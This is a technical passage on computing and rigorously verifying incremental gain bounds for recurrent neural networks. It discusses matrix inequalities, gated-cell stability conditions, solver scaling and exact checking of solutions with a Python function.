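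For a larger network, one can run two different short inputs from the same initial state and then continue both runs with the same constant input. If the runs settle at different stable states with different outputs, the gain is infinite. To check stability, one can compute the slopes S at each resting state and confirm that all eigenvalues of SW have modulus below 1. Without this check, a slow return could look like a permanent difference. The gradient search for the attained gain can help find suitable inputs, since its result keeps rising with sequence length if the gain is infinite.

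Some tasks require latching. If an alarm must stay on after a brief signal, some pair of inputs with a finite difference must produce outputs that differ forever. Every network that performs this task on sequences of unlimited length therefore has infinite gain.

### Errors in the setup

A common error is to leave `beta` at 1 for a sigmoid network. With the correct value of 1/4, a finite bound exists whenever ‖W‖ is below 4. The factor must multiply both W and U, because multiplying only U leaves the infeasible part of the inequality unchanged.

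A quick test is to multiply W by 0.9/(β‖W‖). The scaled norm is then 0.9, and the program must return a finite number. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a wrong sign or block in the matrix, or a numerical failure. `gain_bound` also returns infinity when the solver stops with an inaccurate solution. Inputs in very different units can cause such a failure, although units don't affect feasibility in exact arithmetic.

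If the shrunken network passes, you can increase the factor in steps towards 1. A bound that rises smoothly and diverges before the factor reaches 1 suggests a real limit of the weights or the method. For the neuron with recurrent weight 1.2, the bound diverges at a factor of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

### Networks that forget without a quadratic proof

Biases can stabilise a network for which the program finds no bound. Consider

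x₁(t+1) = tanh(1.2 x₂(t) + 3),  x₂(t+1) = tanh(1.2 x₁(t) + u(t)),  y(t) = x₂(t).

If both slopes are 1, the linear system has eigenvalues 1.2 and −1.2, so no P and Λ satisfy the condition. But x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's argument stays above 1.8 and its slope stays below 0.104. A difference that travels once around the loop shrinks to at most 1.2 · 1.2 · 0.104 ≈ 15 per cent of its original size. The gain is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.18.

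Here, a finite bound can be obtained by giving each neuron its own upper slope, which multiplies its rows of W and U. With `beta` passed as a column with entries 0.104 and 1, `gain_bound` returns about 1.18. This bound holds for every input, provided that the initial states lie in [−1, 1].

In other cases, such as the continuous-time example of Gokhale and colleagues, each choice of slopes has a matrix P that works, but no single P works for all of them. Narrower slope intervals may still help.

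### The price of memory

A finite bound can be large because the network retains information for a long time. With recurrent weight 0.99, the single tanh neuron has the bound |bc|/(1 − 0.99) = 100 |bc|, and half of a small disturbance remains after 69 steps. The bound is exact for this neuron, so a tighter method could not lower it.

The size of the gain depends on which errors matter. For decisions based on the last output, the relevant measure is the energy-to-peak gain, which for the same neuron is |bc|/√(1 − 0.99²), or only about 7.1 |bc|. A small input weight also lowers the gain. With b = 0.01 and c = 1, the neuron computes a slow average and has gain 1, but a single event changes its state by only 1 per cent of the event's size.

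Suppose instead that a small pulse of size 1 must still contribute τ to the output after N further steps. In the linear range this requires |bc| aᴺ ≥ τ, so the gain is at least τ/(aᴺ(1 − a)). This lower bound is smallest at a = N/(N + 1), where it is about 2.7 τN for large N. A single unit that retains the full pulse (τ = 1) for 100 steps must therefore have a gain of at least 273.

Using more units can avoid this high gain. In a chain of 100 units, each of which passes its value to the next, a small pulse emerges at the end almost unchanged, and the chain has gain 1. But the chain keeps no trace of the pulse after that. The high gain comes from holding a value in one unit through feedback, where new errors keep adding to old ones.

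### Why gated cells do not fit

The LSTM and the GRU, a simpler gated cell, control their memory by multiplying signals. A GRU layer computes

x(t+1) = z ∘ x(t) + (1 − z) ∘ tanh(W_r u(t) + U_r (f ∘ x(t)) + b_r),

where ∘ multiplies vectors component by component. The gates z and f are sigmoids of linear combinations of u(t) and x(t), with weights W_z, U_z and W_f, U_f. For two runs, the first product changes by

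zᵃ ∘ xᵃ − zᵇ ∘ xᵇ = zᵃ ∘ Δx + xᵇ ∘ Δz.

The matrix inequality requires each nonlinearity to be a scalar, slope-restricted function of a linear combination. The product of a gate and a state does not meet this requirement, because a change in the gate has an effect proportional to the state.

Hilgert and Schwung (2025) argue formally in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* that gates are incompatible with a related method, which adds integrals of the activations to the storage function. For products of several signals, such an integral generally depends on the path of integration. Their argument does not rule out a quadratic storage function for differences. If bounds on the states and gates are known, the coefficients zᵃ and xᵇ above are also bounded, which is enough for an incremental analysis.

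Hilgert and Schwung propose a modified cell instead. Its update gate is a trained constant, and the other gate enters the argument of tanh as an added term rather than a factor. They report that it matches the accuracy of a GRU and an LSTM at predicting the remaining life of jet engines. They certify the stability of a control loop, but the general form of the gain inequality also covers the cell because it contains only scalar activations. The drawback is that the update rate no longer adapts to the input.

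### Stability conditions for gated cells

For standard gated cells, most results are sufficient conditions for incremental input-to-state stability. This property limits the distance between two states to a fading term for the initial difference plus a term that grows with the largest input difference. It resembles the peak bound more than the ℓ2 gain. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derive a condition for GRUs whose inputs and initial states lie in [−1, 1]. The states then never leave this range, because each new state is a weighted average of two numbers within it. Their condition is

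‖U_r‖ (‖U_f‖/4 + σ_f) + k ‖U_z‖ < 1,  k = (1 + φ)/(4(1 − σ_z)).

Here the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, and σ_f, σ_z and φ are upper bounds on the two gates and on the magnitude of the tanh term. If a gate can stay nearly closed to new values, σ_z approaches 1 and k becomes very large, so the condition almost rules out long memory.

Bonassi and colleagues warn that such conditions "might be very conservative". For example, a single GRU unit without biases whose six weights are all 0.5 fails the condition, because the left-hand side is about 1.25. But the unit still contracts for inputs and states in [−1, 1], because the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one stays below 0.85.

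Where the condition holds, the same estimates give a bound on the largest state difference per unit of the largest input difference:

(‖W_r‖ + ‖U_r‖ ‖W_f‖/4 + k ‖W_z‖) / (1 − ‖U_r‖ (‖U_f‖/4 + σ_f) − k ‖U_z‖).

With all six weights at 0.25, the bound is about 0.87. The true value when starting from the zero state is between 0.29 and 0.44, so the bound is two to three times too large. It can be even looser for larger layers, because the norms ignore cancellation between weights of opposite sign.

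In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) make earlier conditions for LSTMs less conservative by bounding the states more tightly. They first assume that the hidden state lies in [−1, 1] and use this range to bound the gates. The gate bounds limit the cell state, which narrows the range of the hidden state, and the calculation repeats with the narrower range. The condition requires all eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix for each layer to have modulus below 1. On 20 networks with random weights, 20 repetitions lowered the largest modulus by 32 per cent on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition. On networks trained to predict water levels in two tanks, they found a much smaller improvement in the resulting bounds.

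Their method bounds the recovery time, which is how long the outputs need to come within a chosen tolerance of each other once the inputs agree again. Recovery time is useful in practice and can't be read from γ, but it isn't a gain. The bound is also limited by the network's memory, because one entry of the 2 × 2 matrix is the largest possible value of the forget gate, and the modulus cannot be smaller than that.

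Some published results sound similar but do not bound the incremental gain. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a condition under which the states of an LSTM stay bounded, but this condition does not guarantee that two runs approach each other. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, fit a linear model to the recorded states of a trained LSTM and compute the gain of that model. Without a bound on the fitting error for all inputs, the LSTM's own gain may be larger.

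### Weaker guarantees for the same network

If the weights can't be changed, getting a finite bound requires settling for a weaker guarantee. Unrolling the network over a fixed number of time steps always gives a finite bound, but for an unstable network that bound grows rapidly with the number of steps.

An exponentially weighted gain covers all lengths but gives later errors less weight. For a number r > 1, require

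V(Δx(t+1))/r² − V(Δx(t)) ≤ γ² |Δu(t)|² − |Δy(t)|².

Multiplying by r⁻²ᵗ and summing over time gives, for equal initial states,

Σ r⁻²ᵗ |Δy(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ r⁻²ᵗ |Δu(t)|².

In `gain_bound`, this only changes `P - 2 * L` to `P / r**2 - 2 * L`. For a single neuron, the bound is |bc|/(r − |a|), provided that r exceeds |a|. The latching unit with weight 1.2 thus has a weighted gain of 10 for r = 1.3. Revay and colleagues mention a similar relaxation of their contraction condition for "slowly expanding" networks. The guarantee weakens quickly. With r = 1.3, the permitted output error is about 14 times as large after ten steps as at the start. The weighted gain therefore suits short predictions but is of little use for a decision at the end of a long sequence.

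Restricting the input range can preserve the ordinary gain. If the latching unit starts at 0.659 and receives only non-negative inputs, its state stays in the invariant region from 0.659 to 1. The slope of tanh there is at most 0.566, so the gain is at most 0.566/(1 − 1.2 · 0.566) ≈ 1.77. This bound requires both runs to start in the region and receive only non-negative inputs. A pulse of −0.8, for example, could flip the unit.

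For a larger network, interval arithmetic can check whether a candidate region maps into itself. Starting from the full range [−1, 1] won't help with a latching unit, because this range contains both stable states. The region must exclude one of them, so the certificate doesn't cover runs that start there.

### Training for a finite gain

Retraining with a penalty for violating a stability condition can restore a finite bound for all inputs without changing the architecture. For plain networks, penalizing ‖W‖ is simple but stricter than necessary, because it rules out networks that the matrix inequality could certify.

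The GRU and LSTM conditions can be added to the training loss in the same way. Bonassi and colleagues tested this on a simulated system of four tanks, and *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) enforced conditions for multi-layer LSTMs on measurements from a brake-by-wire system. Both report good models. Yoshihara and colleagues varied the strictness of their condition on the two-tank task and found that faster recovery came with larger prediction errors. They expect the accuracy loss and the looseness of their recovery bound to become more serious on tasks that need longer memory. A penalty does not guarantee that the final weights satisfy the condition, so they must still be checked after training.

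Recurrent equilibrium networks are parameterized so that a finite bound always exists. Revay and colleagues start from a free matrix X and form XᵀX + εI with a small ε > 0. This matrix is always positive definite, and its blocks determine weights that satisfy the contraction inequality. For a prescribed gain, the construction adds further terms. Ordinary gradient descent on X therefore never leaves the set of certified networks, whereas the earlier robust recurrent networks needed a barrier function. Even if the user prescribes only contraction, the resulting network has a finite gain.

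On the F-16 vibration data, the version with only contraction built in had a test error of 16.2 per cent, compared with 17.2 to 30.0 per cent for the versions with a prescribed gain. The contracting version did slightly better than an LSTM with a similar number of parameters, so requiring stability alone did not noticeably increase the error on this task. The earlier robust recurrent network, also constrained only to be contracting, had an error of about 24 per cent.

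Stability can improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiment with four masses and springs, Revay and colleagues trained on forces with a standard deviation of 3 newtons and tested on weaker and stronger ones. Errors rose quickly away from the training range for the LSTM and the plain recurrent network, and much more slowly for the stable models.

Both experiments involve damped mechanical systems, in which the effects of disturbances fade. A contracting model is a poor choice for a system with several resting states, such as a switch or an alarm that must stay on. Any two runs of a contracting model converge if they receive the same input from some point on, so the model cannot store even one bit indefinitely.

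## Larger networks and the reliability of the solver's answer

For a plain network with 128 hidden units, the stationary program has 8,385 unknowns: 8,256 in the symmetric matrix P, 128 in Λ, and γ². The most accurate general solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a system of linear equations at every iteration, with one equation per unknown. The matrix of this system is usually dense, so the memory needed to store it grows with the fourth power of the number of hidden units, and the time needed to factorise it grows with the sixth. Doubling the number of hidden units therefore takes 16 times the memory and 64 times the time.

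| Hidden units | Unknowns with a full P | Memory for one linear system | Unknowns with a diagonal P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,385 | 0.6 GB | 129 |
| 256 | 33,153 | 8.8 GB | 257 |
| 512 | 131,841 | 139 GB | 513 |

At just under 300 hidden units, this one matrix fills the 16 GB of an ordinary laptop, whatever the sequence length.

### Fewer unknowns

Since nearly all the unknowns are in P, restricting P reduces their number the most. If P is diagonal, the best multipliers are Λ = P, for the same reason as in the single neuron, so only n + 1 unknowns remain. The program then finds a bound exactly when some rescaling of the hidden units brings the norm of W below 1.

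A bound computed with a diagonal P does not use the fact that slopes are never negative. It also holds for activations with slopes between −1 and 1, because V then depends only on the squares of the individual state differences. For the two tanh units with W = 0.5 I, U = (1, 1)ᵀ and C = (1, −1), restricting P to be diagonal raises the bound from 2 to 2.67.

An intermediate form is P = D + CᵀMC, where D is diagonal and M is a small symmetric matrix with one row per output. It includes the optimal P for the two tanh units and the P that gave a bound of 10 for the network with two rows (0.9, −0.9), where every diagonal P fails. With 128 hidden units and three outputs, the program has 263 unknowns. Two small examples don't show how well this form works on trained networks, but trying it takes little computation, and every solution gives a valid bound.

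*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much rescaling alone lowers the product of norms for a feedforward network. For a three-layer ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with 100 neurons per layer, the product was 26.78. Optimising the scale of each neuron lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works through the layers one at a time, reached a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved slightly more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the remaining gap almost disappears in other cases, such as some networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

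Fixing the ratios between the multipliers is a poor way to save time here. Setting Λ = λI removes only 127 of the 8,385 unknowns in the stationary program for 128 units, and the program can then give a bound only if ‖W‖ is below 2. The ReLU network whose W has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) has ‖W‖ = 2.06, so a common multiplier gives no bound, while separate multipliers give the network's exact gain of 4.56. Kuang and colleagues describe the same weakness in the LipSDP variant with one multiplier per layer. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes, but it does change the bound from a common multiplier.

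### Less memory for the same program

First-order methods keep all the unknowns and avoid the large linear system. They improve P and Λ over many steps that each take little computation, using the largest eigenvalue of the matrix as a guide. Wang and colleagues use one such method, EP-LipSDP, for feedforward networks. It rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal value. First-order methods converge slowly near the optimum, but a rough solution is still useful because a slightly larger γ can often turn it into a valid bound.

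The large matrix constraint in an unrolled program can also be split into smaller ones, because the matrix links only neighbouring time steps. A matrix with this pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of small negative semidefinite blocks, each covering two neighbouring steps. Splitting it loses no accuracy, but the number of blocks grows with the length of the sequence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the split and unsplit programs gave the same bounds for feedforward networks of up to 60 layers, and both ran out of memory at 80 layers.

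The layer-by-layer recursion of Pauli and colleagues, which runs backwards from the output, needs even less memory. In a recurrent network every layer has the same weights, so we can fix Λ and γ and repeat a single formula, starting from P₀ = 0:

Pₖ₊₁ = CᵀC + WᵀΛ (2Λ − Pₖ − ΛUUᵀΛ/γ²)⁻¹ ΛW.

If some P satisfies the stationary inequality strictly for this Λ and γ, the matrices Pₖ increase towards the smallest such P. If no P satisfies it even with equality, the matrix in parentheses eventually stops being positive definite. For the tanh neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 1, setting λ = 5 and γ = 2.6 gives the sequence 0, 2.76, 3.53, 3.89 and so on, with a limit of 4.49. With γ = 2.4, below the true gain of 2.5, the recursion fails. Each round takes only a few operations on n × n matrices.

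The choice of Λ limits how tight the bound can be. Λ can come from the program with a diagonal P, which for the two tanh units gives Λ = 2.67 I and a bound of 2.67. Keeping this Λ and allowing a full P in the recursion lowers the bound to 2.31. The remaining gap to 2 arises because Λ and P are not optimised together.

ECLipsE works from the input to the output and picks new multipliers at every layer. Xu and Sivaranjani extended it to neurons with different slope intervals, with computation that grows linearly with depth. A recurrent network requires two changes. The recursion must include a term with U, because new inputs arrive at every step and not only at the first layer. The multipliers must also stay the same from step to step, since otherwise the bound holds only for the sequence length for which we computed it.

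The recursion of Pauli and colleagues also works for layers with linear memory, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t). A network that alternates these layers with activations has no activation inside a feedback loop, so it can be analysed layer by layer without unrolling.

### Deep networks inside a feedback loop

The state update of a recurrent network can itself be a deep network. Wang and colleagues developed a method that covers this case, since it applies to linear systems in feedback with a feedforward network of N layers. Their equations also include an uncertain component, which isn't needed to describe a recurrent network.

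Let ξ contain the state and the external inputs, let h₁, …, h_N be the outputs of the layers, and let w = h_N be the signal that returns to the linear system. The full matrix inequality has the form

S(Δξ, Δw) + Q(Δξ, Δh₁, …, Δh_N) < 0

for all differences that are not all zero. The quadratic expression S contains P and γ, and Q contains the weights and multipliers of all the layers. The linear system interacts with the network only through ξ and w, so the inner layers don't appear in S. This makes it possible to separate the two expressions with a third one,

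Y(Δξ, Δw) = Δξᵀ Y₁ Δξ + 2 Δξᵀ Y₃ Δw + Δwᵀ Y₂ Δw,

and to require S < Y and Q + Y < 0. Adding these two inequalities gives back the full one. Conversely, if the full inequality holds, a Y slightly larger than S satisfies both. The separation therefore loses nothing.

For two actual runs Q is never negative, so the second inequality guarantees Y ≤ 0. With Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L and Y₃ = 0, this means |Δw|² ≤ L |Δξ|², an ordinary Lipschitz bound of √L for the network. The small-gain test uses only this bound. A general Y can also describe the direction in which the network's output moves. Consider

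x(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + 0.7 tanh(x(t)) + u(t),  y(t) = x(t).

The small-gain test uses only the Lipschitz constant of tanh, which is 1. The function −tanh has the same constant but would produce slopes down to −1.2 and make the system unstable, so the test finds no bound. With tanh, the slopes lie between −0.5 and 0.2, and the full inequality gives the exact gain of 2.

The inequality Q + Y < 0 still contains every layer. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues fix Y₁ and use a fast Lipschitz estimator to choose the multipliers of the first N − 1 layers. Eliminating a variable means inserting the value that makes the expression largest. In Q, each layer appears only together with its two neighbours, so eliminating ξ, h₁, h₂ and so on in order leaves a matrix of the next layer's width each time:

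Ξ₁ = Y₁,  Ξₗ₊₁ = −2Λₗ − Λₗ Wₗ Ξₗ⁻¹ Wₗᵀ Λₗ.

After the elimination, only h_{N−1} and w remain. The matrix Y₃ complicates the elimination because it links ξ directly to w. Each step passes this link on to the next layer, which creates terms quadratic in Y₃. An additional block with as many rows as ξ has entries makes the inequality linear again. The number of rows in the reduced matrix is therefore the length of ξ plus the widths of the last two layers. In one example with 100 layers of 50 neurons, the elimination reduces the matrix from 5,008 rows to 108.

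This reduction can loosen the bound because the estimator sets most of the multipliers without accounting for the feedback loop. An alternating procedure recovers much of the lost tightness. For a fixed γ, it relaxes S < Y by a number ν and minimises ν over P, Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's multipliers. A negative ν proves the bound. Otherwise, the procedure keeps Y₂, Y₃ and all the multipliers fixed and improves Y₁, which requires eliminating the layers from the output side. The new Y₁ gives the estimator a different weighting of the inputs for the next round. Updating Y₁ never increases ν, but choosing new multipliers can. Wang and colleagues stop after at most ten rounds. If the procedure fails to prove the bound, the full inequality may still have a solution.

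The comparison used two synthetic systems with 50 neurons per layer. The table shows incremental gain bounds for the larger system, whose linear part has five states. ECLipsE-GC is an estimator that chooses the multipliers using explicit formulas.

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inequality | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
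| Reduced, with EP-LipSDP | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Small gain, with EP-LipSDP | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Reduced, with ECLipsE-GC | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain, with ECLipsE-GC | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

At 20 layers, the reduced inequality with the better estimator closes 93 per cent of the gap between the small-gain bound and the bound from the full inequality. For the spacecraft docking problem, it gives a bound of 1.23, close to the full inequality's 1.15. At 5,000 layers, only the estimators with explicit formulas produce a result.

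Wang and colleagues report that the reduced method takes about as long as the small-gain test, but their times cover only a single run at the final value of γ. They found that value by lowering the bound in steps of 0.01 and solving the problem again at each step, so the whole computation takes considerably longer.

The method suits recurrent networks with a small state and a deep update function. With 20 state variables, 5 inputs and ten layers of 200 neurons in the update, the matrix shrinks from 2,025 rows to 425. A plain recurrent network has only one layer in its update, so there is nothing to eliminate. The reduction also doesn't shrink P, which accounts for most of the computation when the state is large. The method doesn't apply directly to stacked recurrent layers, because each layer has its own memory, so its activations appear in S.

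### From the solver's γ to a proof

A solver's γ is approximate. *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (2013) explains that numerical solvers for semidefinite programs cannot guarantee the quality of their output in advance. Solvers stop once the constraints hold within a tolerance, so the largest eigenvalue of the matrix may be slightly positive. This is likely at the optimum, where the matrix is usually on the boundary between definite and indefinite. For the single neuron with γ² = 6.25, the quadratic expression is exactly zero for one combination of differences. If the solver returns γ² = 6.2499, the expression is positive for that combination and the proof fails.

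The solver's error is usually tiny, but it can lead to a finite bound for a network whose gain is infinite. For the accumulator x(t+1) = max(0, x(t) + u(t)), no finite γ is valid. Yet P = Λ = 10⁸ and γ = 10⁸ give a largest eigenvalue of only about 1. A solver that measures errors relative to the size of the entries could accept this as a solution. Very large values of P or γ are therefore a warning sign.

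The repair first loosens the bound slightly, for example by increasing γ by 0.1 per cent. With γ fixed at this new value, a second solve finds the P and Λ that make the matrix as negative as possible. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022) uses a similar second solve near the optimal value before proving its bounds rigorously. P and Λ are then fixed as well. They need not be optimal, because any symmetric P and diagonal Λ that satisfy the inequality prove the bound.

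The last step is to check that one matrix is positive definite, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot guarantee because of rounding. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) uses interval arithmetic, which encloses every number between two limits that account for rounding. It factorises the matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on the diagonal and D is diagonal. If all the intervals on the diagonal of D are positive, the matrix is positive definite. The method can confirm this only for matrices far enough from the boundary of the positive definite set, so γ must be increased first.

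Exact fractions also work, since every floating-point number is a fraction. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) converts an approximate factor of the solution into a rational matrix in order to bound the smallest eigenvalue rigorously. The following function applies this idea to the stationary inequality, with the same NumPy import as `gain_bound` and with `lam` as the vector of multipliers:

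```python
from fractions import Fraction

def is_proved(W, U, C, P, lam, gamma):
    exact = np.vectorize(lambda v: Fraction(float(v)), otypes=[object])
    W, U, C, P, lam = map(exact, (W, U, C, (P + P.T) / 2, lam))
    n, m = U.shape
    LW, LU = lam[:, None] * W, lam[:, None] * U
    Z = exact(np.zeros((n, m)))
    G = Fraction(float(gamma))**2 * exact(np.eye(m))
    K = np.block([[P - C.T @ C, -LW.T,               Z],
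                  [-LW,         2*np.diag(lam) - P, -LU],
                  [Z.T,         -LU.T,               G]])
    Kf = K.astype(float)
    mu = np.linalg.eigvalsh(Kf)[0] / 2
    if mu <= 1e-12 * abs(Kf).max():
        return False                          # too close to the boundary
    F = exact(np.linalg.cholesky(Kf - mu * np.eye(len(Kf))))
    R = K - F @ F.T                           # exact remainder
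    d = np.diag(R)
    return all(d > abs(R).sum(axis=1) - abs(d))
```

K is the negative of the matrix in the inequality, so it must be positive definite. The function writes K as FFᵀ + R, where FFᵀ is always positive semidefinite. Every diagonal entry of R must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which makes R positive definite. Rounding errors in F don't matter, because R contains them exactly. For the single neuron with P = Λ = 5, the function confirms γ = 2.501 and rejects 2.5. With 128 hidden units, computing FFᵀ takes about 17 million multiplications of fractions, so interval arithmetic is better for larger networks.

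The function must receive the weights of the network to be certified. Multiplying them in floating point by a factor for the slope interval or the units changes them slightly unless the factor is a power of two, so it is safer to do this multiplication in fractions too.

A solver's claim that no solution exists is also approximate. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) notes that computed certificates of infeasibility satisfy their constraints only within tolerances, and it encloses a true certificate in small intervals. For the stationary program, a clearly unstable choice of slopes, which `diagnose` looks for, is simpler evidence of infeasibility.

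### Rounding in the deployed network

Even an exact check proves a result only for the network evaluated in real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every intermediate result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are.

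Murray searched for failures of a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For each of three image classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic, he found inputs whose class changed within the certified radius. These radii were tiny, between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used for these classifiers, his search found no failures among the test images.

He then added 10⁶ to every bias in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and 9,549 of 10,000 images were still certified at a radius of 0.3. But subtracting such large numbers magnifies rounding errors, and for 24 of the certified images he found a nearby image that the classifier labelled differently. The manipulation didn't show in the Lipschitz bound, which, like the stationary bound, doesn't depend on the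 biases.

Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound L and adds a separate bound on rounding error. The margin must exceed Lε plus the largest possible rounding errors at the clean input and at any disturbed input. He proves this for feedforward networks whose activations can be computed without rounding, which includes the ReLU but not tanh or the sigmoid.

A similar limit is possible for contracting recurrent networks. Suppose rounding changes the state by at most e at each step, including the error in computing tanh. With P and α from the program for the peak bound, the output then differs from its real-number value by at most

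e √λ_max(P) / (1 − √α)

at any length, where λ_max(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P. Older rounding errors fade like any other disturbance. For the single neuron with P = 1, α = 0.8 and e = 10⁻⁷, the difference stays below 10⁻⁶. Both the clean and the disturbed run can be off by this amount, so a decision with a threshold needs twice the limit as additional margin. Finding a valid e for a particular network requires error bounds for its matrix products and for the tanh routine on the hardware that runs it.
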